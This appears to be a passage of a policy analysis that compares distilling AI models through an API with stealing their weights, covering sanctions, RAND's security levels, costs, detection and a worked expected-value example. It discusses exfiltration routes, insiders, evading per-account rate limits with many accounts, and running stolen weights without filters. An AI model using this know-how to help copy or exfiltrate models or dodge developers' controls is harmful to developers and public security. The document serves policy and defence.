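No company appears to have been put on the Entity List for distillation. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reported in mid-October that the government had not done so despite two months of speculation. A month later, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still calling for such listings. The Act works only if the threat of punishment deters distillers, since nothing in it blocks a query. Hansen therefore overstates its effect in arguing that it would keep new technology out of foreign hands.

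Z.ai is the closest thing to a test of whether listing holds back an AI company. Commerce listed the company, then usually called Zhipu, in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. In a joint report with the Select Committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says that NIST has since identified a Z.ai model as the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. The listing didn't stop Z.ai from building strong models, though the company might have progressed faster without it.

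A company such as Moonshot may have even less to lose. It already needs a licence for the most advanced American chips, and Anthropic already refuses to sell to it. A listing would extend the licence requirement to ordinary servers, software and other American technology. If a Moonshot subsidiary owned a data centre in Thailand, the bill would let the committee list the subsidiary too. But if Moonshot rented computing power from an independent Thai company, listing Moonshot would not by itself stop that company from buying American equipment. The November rule on overseas data centres addresses this more directly because it covers rented computing power.

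The Entity List also restricts only what a company can receive, so Americans could still download a listed company's weights, and copies already on their computers would keep working. The Homeland Security Committee points out that users can adapt and rename an open model, which makes it hard to trace.

Freezing property would do more damage to a company that earns money abroad. American customers couldn't pay for its API, and American cloud providers couldn't do business with it. The committee reports that some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences, so they have more revenue at risk than when they gave their models away. Alibaba would have far more to lose than a small laboratory, because its shares trade in New York and it does business around the world. Sanctions on Alibaba would also hurt American investors, which may make the government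 reluctant to impose them.

Even a freeze might not cover the weights. The emergency powers law exempts "information or informational materials", and judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked the first attempt to ban TikTok. A company that publishes its weights for free could argue that the exemption applies to them.

The public list might discourage American companies from using a listed distiller's models, even though the law would still allow it. In its investigation, the committee asked Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere about their use of Chinese models. A company in their position might switch to another model to avoid explaining its choice to Congress. The distiller would then lose some customers, but its access to Claude would not be reduced.

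## Stealing the weights or querying the API

If measures against distillation succeed, a company or government that wants to copy a model may try to steal its weights instead. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, lists distillation among 38 ways of taking a model, along with hacking, bribery and armed break-ins. Distillation doesn't require access to the weights, but it yields less than stealing them would.

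### What the copier gets

A thief who copies the weights has the complete model, including any abilities that the developer's filters keep from customers. According to RAND, the thief then needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together. The thief might work out the architecture from the file itself. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a leading model cost less than $5 per million tokens.

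A government could afford that for its own staff. Selling access to a stolen model would be harder. Banerjee's short blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?* argues that a thief couldn't compete on price because the original developer has more chips and runs the model more cheaply.

Distillation produces only a student model with some of the teacher's abilities, but the distiller can sell or publish that model under its own name, whereas a company that offered a stolen model would risk exposing the theft.

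Neither route provides everything needed to build the next model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the RAND report, points out that weights reveal only some of the methods behind a model. The rest are spread across code, documents, conversations and researchers' memories. A thief could therefore have a working copy of Claude Fable 5 and still be unable to train its successor. Banerjee suggests that a model trained on its developer's internal documents might be an exception, because it could explain the methods to anyone who asked.

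In principle, a buyer could also calculate the weights from enough answers. RAND reports that researchers have used ordinary API access to recover the table of numbers that connects tokens to the internal calculations of several OpenAI models. That table is a small part of a large model. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about extracting the rest, with opinions ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible.

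### Cost, skill and risk

| | Stealing the weights | Distilling through the API |
|---|---|---|
| **Result** | The complete model, without filters | A student with some of the teacher's abilities |
| **Main costs** | Breaking in or recruiting an insider, then chips to run the model | Buying answers, then chips to train and run a student |
| **Skills** | Hacking or espionage | AI development and managing many accounts |
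| **Chance of detection** | Uncertain, and discovery may take years | High for large campaigns, but often after the distiller has collected a lot |
| **Legal exposure** | Clearly a crime in the United States | Unsettled, and greatest where the distiller used deception |
| **When a new model appears** | Steal again | Send the prompts to the new model and train again |

TDWI's *What Is Model Stealing* (2026) compares a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of queries with the hundreds of millions it would cost to train a similar model. It gives no source for either figure, and the first looks low for the biggest campaigns. MiniMax's exchanges with Claude would have cost $4.9 million at the highest estimate, which is still cheap for an AI company.

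The cost of a theft is harder to estimate. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. It also gives $500,000 as an example price for a flaw that lets an attacker run code through the Chrome browser. A thief might need several such tools, but adding up their prices overstates the cost to a state that already has them and can reuse them.

RAND judged that eight of the 38 methods were probably feasible only for the hackers of leading states. An insider could avoid much of the difficulty, and the experts generally agreed that insiders were a serious risk. A distiller needs neither hackers nor insiders, because its engineers already know how to choose prompts and train models, and it can pay resellers to keep replacing the accounts.

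The size of a weights file gives the developer a chance to notice a theft. If the file is 3 terabytes and the developer limits the data leaving the servers that hold it to 1 megabyte per second, enough for about 250,000 tokens of text each second, copying the file would take about 35 days, even using the whole connection. The limit would do little against a distiller, because five billion tokens of answers come to only about 20 gigabytes and the connection has to carry answers anyway. RAND's experts disagreed about such limits. Some thought they would be very effective without much inconvenience, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and seriously hurt legitimate use.

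The developer's logs record every request a distiller makes, but distillers who are caught usually lose little more than their accounts. Just Security describes them as having a high expected benefit and almost no expected downside. Someone who steals the weights risks much more. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Ding had taken files about Google's AI chips and data-centre software, not weights, but the same laws would apply to an employee who copied a secret model.

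Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that distillation isn't theft, but that the hacking law might cover distillers who evade a ban or use false credentials. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld the hacking convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to get protected records. Distillers who use stolen accounts do something similar.

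Evidence that distillers had obtained hidden reasoning would strengthen a trade secret claim, but Sokhansanj saw none in July 2026. Anthropic's rule on preserved thinking, introduced the following month, suggests that some had. IAPS's policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* recommends that Congress declare that foreign companies identified under the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act have engaged in significant theft of trade secrets. This would reduce the legal difference between stealing the weights and querying the API. Sokhansanj warns that such a definition could spread into private lawsuits and give developers broad new rights over their models' answers.

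A thief also has to start again with each new model. Anthropic has released Fable 5.1 and 5.2 since June, so someone who had stolen Fable 5 would already be two versions behind. Banerjee points out that a developer would probably tighten its security after a theft, so the thief might get only one chance. A distiller can switch to the new model at once, but it still has to pay for new answers and another round of training.

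### Known attempts to take frontier weights

RAND counts one definite case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in March 2023, while Meta was sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. Neither leak required a break-in, because the developer had already given the weights to outsiders.

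*NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distillation. There appears to be no comparable public accusation that a company has stolen a frontier model's weights. This is consistent with Google Threat Intelligence Group's account of 2025, which describes no direct attacks by state-backed groups. In May 2026, Google reported that criminals had begun attacking the software that AI systems depend on and had tried to move from there into companies' wider networks. Attackers could eventually reach weights this way, but the aims Google describes are ransomware and extortion.

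The lack of known thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. RAND says that most hacking operations of the kind states run go undiscovered for years. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks by the best-resourced states had never become public.

Developers' defences probably wouldn't stop such a state. RAND defines five levels of security:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
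|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

In 2024 RAND considered level 5 impossible to achieve and thought that some of the necessary measures might take five years to develop. In *Security*, a later talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker estimates that most frontier developers are finishing level 2 or approaching level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. Developers don't publish their levels, so this is only one person's estimate. In *Securing AI from exfiltration*, multipliercg writes that work on level 5 continues, but that developers' security teams are trying not to slow down research. If these accounts are right, a leading state that made a serious effort could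 probably steal a frontier model today.

### The argument from digital piracy

One possible reason for the lack of known thefts is that few people need to steal a model when they can buy access to it through an API. A similar argument holds that people pirate less digital media when it is easy to buy.

API access replaces a stolen model only for someone who wants what the API sells. Buying can plausibly replace piracy for music because listeners want to hear the songs, and a streaming subscription gives them nearly everything a pirate copy would, for a modest price and with less trouble.

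A programmer who wants help with code is like the listener. The API supplies the answers, and the programmer would have little use for a file of several terabytes that needs a rack of expensive chips to run. Easy access probably reduces demand for stolen accounts and unofficial resale, though the Chinese market suggests that price matters as well as availability. It prevents very little weight theft, because these users would not have tried to steal the weights anyway.

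A competitor that wants its own model can't easily buy what it needs through an API. Anthropic sells answers but forbids customers to train competing models on them. A competitor can still buy the answers and break that rule. Google says that where models are available as services, breaking into a company is "no longer required" to copy some of their abilities. API access may therefore make competitors less likely to steal weights, because it gives them another way to copy a model's abilities.

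A licence to distill would come closer to the streaming subscription. Apple has one for Gemini, so it has no reason to steal the model or hide that it is distilling it. Anthropic could sell its competitors a similar licence, but they could use it to build models that replace Anthropic's own. Anthropic also considers Chinese companies a security risk, so it would probably refuse them at any price.

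An API is least useful to a state that wants an unrestricted model, because the developer can read its requests, filter the answers and end its access at any time. A commercial API is also unsuitable for a military that might want to plan cyberattacks using computers with no outside connection. Distillation can meet part of this need, as it did for the Chinese military unit that trained an internal model on GPT-3.5's output. But filters may block the abilities a state most wants, which would prevent it from collecting good examples of them.

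Open-weight models may reduce a state's interest in stealing weights more than API access does. Banerjee argues that stealing the best model adds little if a model that anyone can download is only a few months behind the frontier. The state can run the open model in secret and remove its refusals without risking a diplomatic crisis.

Selling access can also make the weights easier to steal. RAND notes that models usually have to be available online, which limits how far a developer can isolate them. A developer could keep a model used only internally on a disconnected network, but selling it to millions of customers requires putting the weights on many servers that communicate with the internet.

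The comparison with piracy has another weakness, because bought music and films were also the source of pirate copies. One person could buy a CD and share the songs with everyone. Even if streaming had satisfied 99% of listeners, the other 1% could still have supplied pirate copies to anyone who wanted them. An API customer can't share the weights, but a company that distills a model and publishes the student gives everyone an imperfect copy. Whether one capable copier publishes the result therefore matters more than how many people want to copy the model.

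### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a stolen model is worth 100 to a copier. Theft costs 15 and succeeds half the time. Distillation costs 2 and reliably produces a student worth 40. All of these numbers are invented. The expected gains are

$$\text{theft: } 0.5 \times 100 - 15 = 35, \qquad \text{distillation: } 0.4 \times 100 - 2 = 38$$

If the copier can choose only one method, it distills. If the developer's defences reduce the student's value from 40 to 10, distillation yields 8 while theft still yields 35, so the copier steals the weights instead. It switches to theft when the student's value falls below 37.

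Whether real defences have such a large effect depends on the skill being copied. Jiang (2026) found in *DistillGuard* that hiding reasoning traces cut a student model's mathematics score from 67.8% to 31.4% but made no difference to its coding. The same defence could therefore make stealing the weights more attractive to someone who wants to copy mathematical ability, but not to someone who wants to copy coding ability.

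The copier doesn't have to choose, however. If it does both, it has the full model when the theft succeeds and the student when it fails:

$$0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times 40 - 15 - 2 = 53$$

The table compares this with other cases, including one in which better security reduces the chance of a successful theft to 10%:

| | Theft only | Distillation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special defences | 35 | 38 | **53** |
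| Student worth 10 instead of 40 | 35 | 8 | **38** |
| Theft succeeds 10% of the time | −5 | **38** | 29 |
| Both defences | −5 | **8** | 2 |

The piracy argument is only partly right, because in the top row API access reduces the incentive to steal by more than half but does not remove it. With no API to distill from, a copier would gain 35 by attempting theft. A copier that already distills would gain 15 by also attempting theft, raising its total from 38 to 53. The attempt would stop being worthwhile only if the student were worth at least 70. A successful theft would then add at most 30, and a 50% chance of gaining 30 is worth only the 15 that the attempt costs.

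Defences against distillation raise the net gain from adding theft from 15 to 30. This doesn't change the decision of a copier that would have both distilled and stolen anyway, but it does change the decision of one whose theft would cost more, say 40. Before that cost, the expected benefit of adding theft is 30 if distillation produces a good student and 45 if the defences make the student poor, so this copier steals only once the defences are in place.

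When theft succeeds only 10% of the time, it is not worth attempting even if distillation becomes worthless, so the developer can weaken distillation as much as it likes without pushing this copier toward theft. Punishment can have the same effect. If theft still succeeded half the time but carried an expected penalty of 40, the copier would lose 5 on average. That might deter an American company with a business to lose, but it would do little to deter a foreign intelligence agency.

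The example may underestimate the gain from both stealing and distilling. A thief can use the stolen model as a private teacher, with access to its full probabilities and raw reasoning traces and no risk of an account ban. The thief could then publish a smaller student without disclosing the theft. The example also covers only one model. If tighter security cut the chance of stealing the next release to 25%, a second attempt would yield 10, while distilling the new model would still yield 38.

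### Models withheld from sale

A developer can make distillation much harder by not selling a model. Anthropic at first let only selected partners use Claude Mythos, so distillers had almost no way to collect its answers. In the example, withholding the model reduces the value of distillation to zero, so theft, still worth 35, becomes the only way to copy it.

The model might also be worth more than 100. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that the real danger to American interests is the theft of models that developers use only internally. Banerjee's reason is that if an unreleased model made AI research five times as fast, a country that stole it could use it to catch up. A released model is less valuable to steal because rivals can already buy its answers and build on them.

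Withholding a model can also make it easier to protect, since the weights can stay on fewer machines and fewer people need access. In the example, theft is no longer worthwhile once its chance of success falls below 15%. It is unknown whether Anthropic made theft of Mythos anywhere near that unlikely to succeed. If it kept the model from the public but ran it on the same kind of servers as its other models, it would have removed the cheaper way to copy Mythos without making theft much harder.

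The restriction didn't stop all unauthorised use. According to Fortune (2026), a handful of people in a private chat group reportedly used Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, partly because one of them was a third-party contractor. The Next Web reported that Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. The group could query the model but apparently didn't get the weights. Even such limited access could matter for distillation, since *s1* used only 1,000 examples. Protecting a restricted model from distillation therefore also depends on how well partners and suppliers secure their access.

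In the spring, IAPS cited the cyber abilities of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as a reason for urgent action against distillation. That reasoning applies to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI was selling, but less so to Mythos, which distillers could hardly access. The more immediate dangers for Mythos were theft and misuse by people who were allowed to use it.

In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the filtered version of Mythos 5. Distillers could now collect the model's answers about ordinary programming, though rarely about cybersecurity or biology. This gave a company that wanted a better coding model much less reason to steal Mythos, but a state that wanted help with cyberattacks had almost as much reason as before. A thief who took the weights from the servers running Fable 5 would also have Mythos 5, because the two share the same weights and the thief could run them without the filters.

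Selling a filtered version may therefore be a reasonable compromise if the developer worries most about competitors stealing its weights. The sale gives competitors something easier to copy than the weights, but it also leads to more distillation. If the developer worries most about hostile states, the sale offers little protection from theft, and the weights need the same security as before.

### Harder to police, easier to limit

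There is rarely a legitimate reason for a weights file to leave its developer's systems, so an unexplained copy is strong evidence of a crime. API answers, however, are routinely sent to paying customers. They become part of an unauthorized distillation campaign only when someone trains a model on them, which happens where the developer can't see it.

A stolen model is also easier to recognise than a distilled one. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to respond in an unusual way to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on a suspect model. This would work only if the thief offered the model to the public and hadn't trained the response away. A model distilled from another's text usually doesn't inherit such rare responses, so to prove distillation the developer must rely on watermarks and statistical tests, which are more fragile.

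On the other hand, a developer has far more control over distillation while it is happening. A successful theft gives the thief all the weights at once, and the developer can't take them back. A distiller has to keep sending requests for days or weeks, and the developer can slow them, charge more, return less information or close the account. Stopping a campaign halfway may still prevent less than half of the benefit, because the distiller keeps the answers it already has, and a small, well-chosen set of examples can teach a student model a lot.

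RAND's benchmark for level 3 already includes a limit on how many requests one set of credentials can make. Wildeford and Bearman also recommend identity checks for API customers, especially heavy users. Suppose a distiller wants 10 million exchanges in 30 days. It needs 334 accounts if each is limited to 1,000 exchanges per day, and 3,334 if the limit is 100. If each verified account costs $100 to obtain through a recruited stranger, the lower limit raises the total cost of the accounts from about $33,000 to $333,000. A large company could afford that, but it might stop a small one. The lower limit would also cut off an honest programmer whose coding agent makes 1,000 requests a day, unless the AI developer knew the customer well enough to make an exception.
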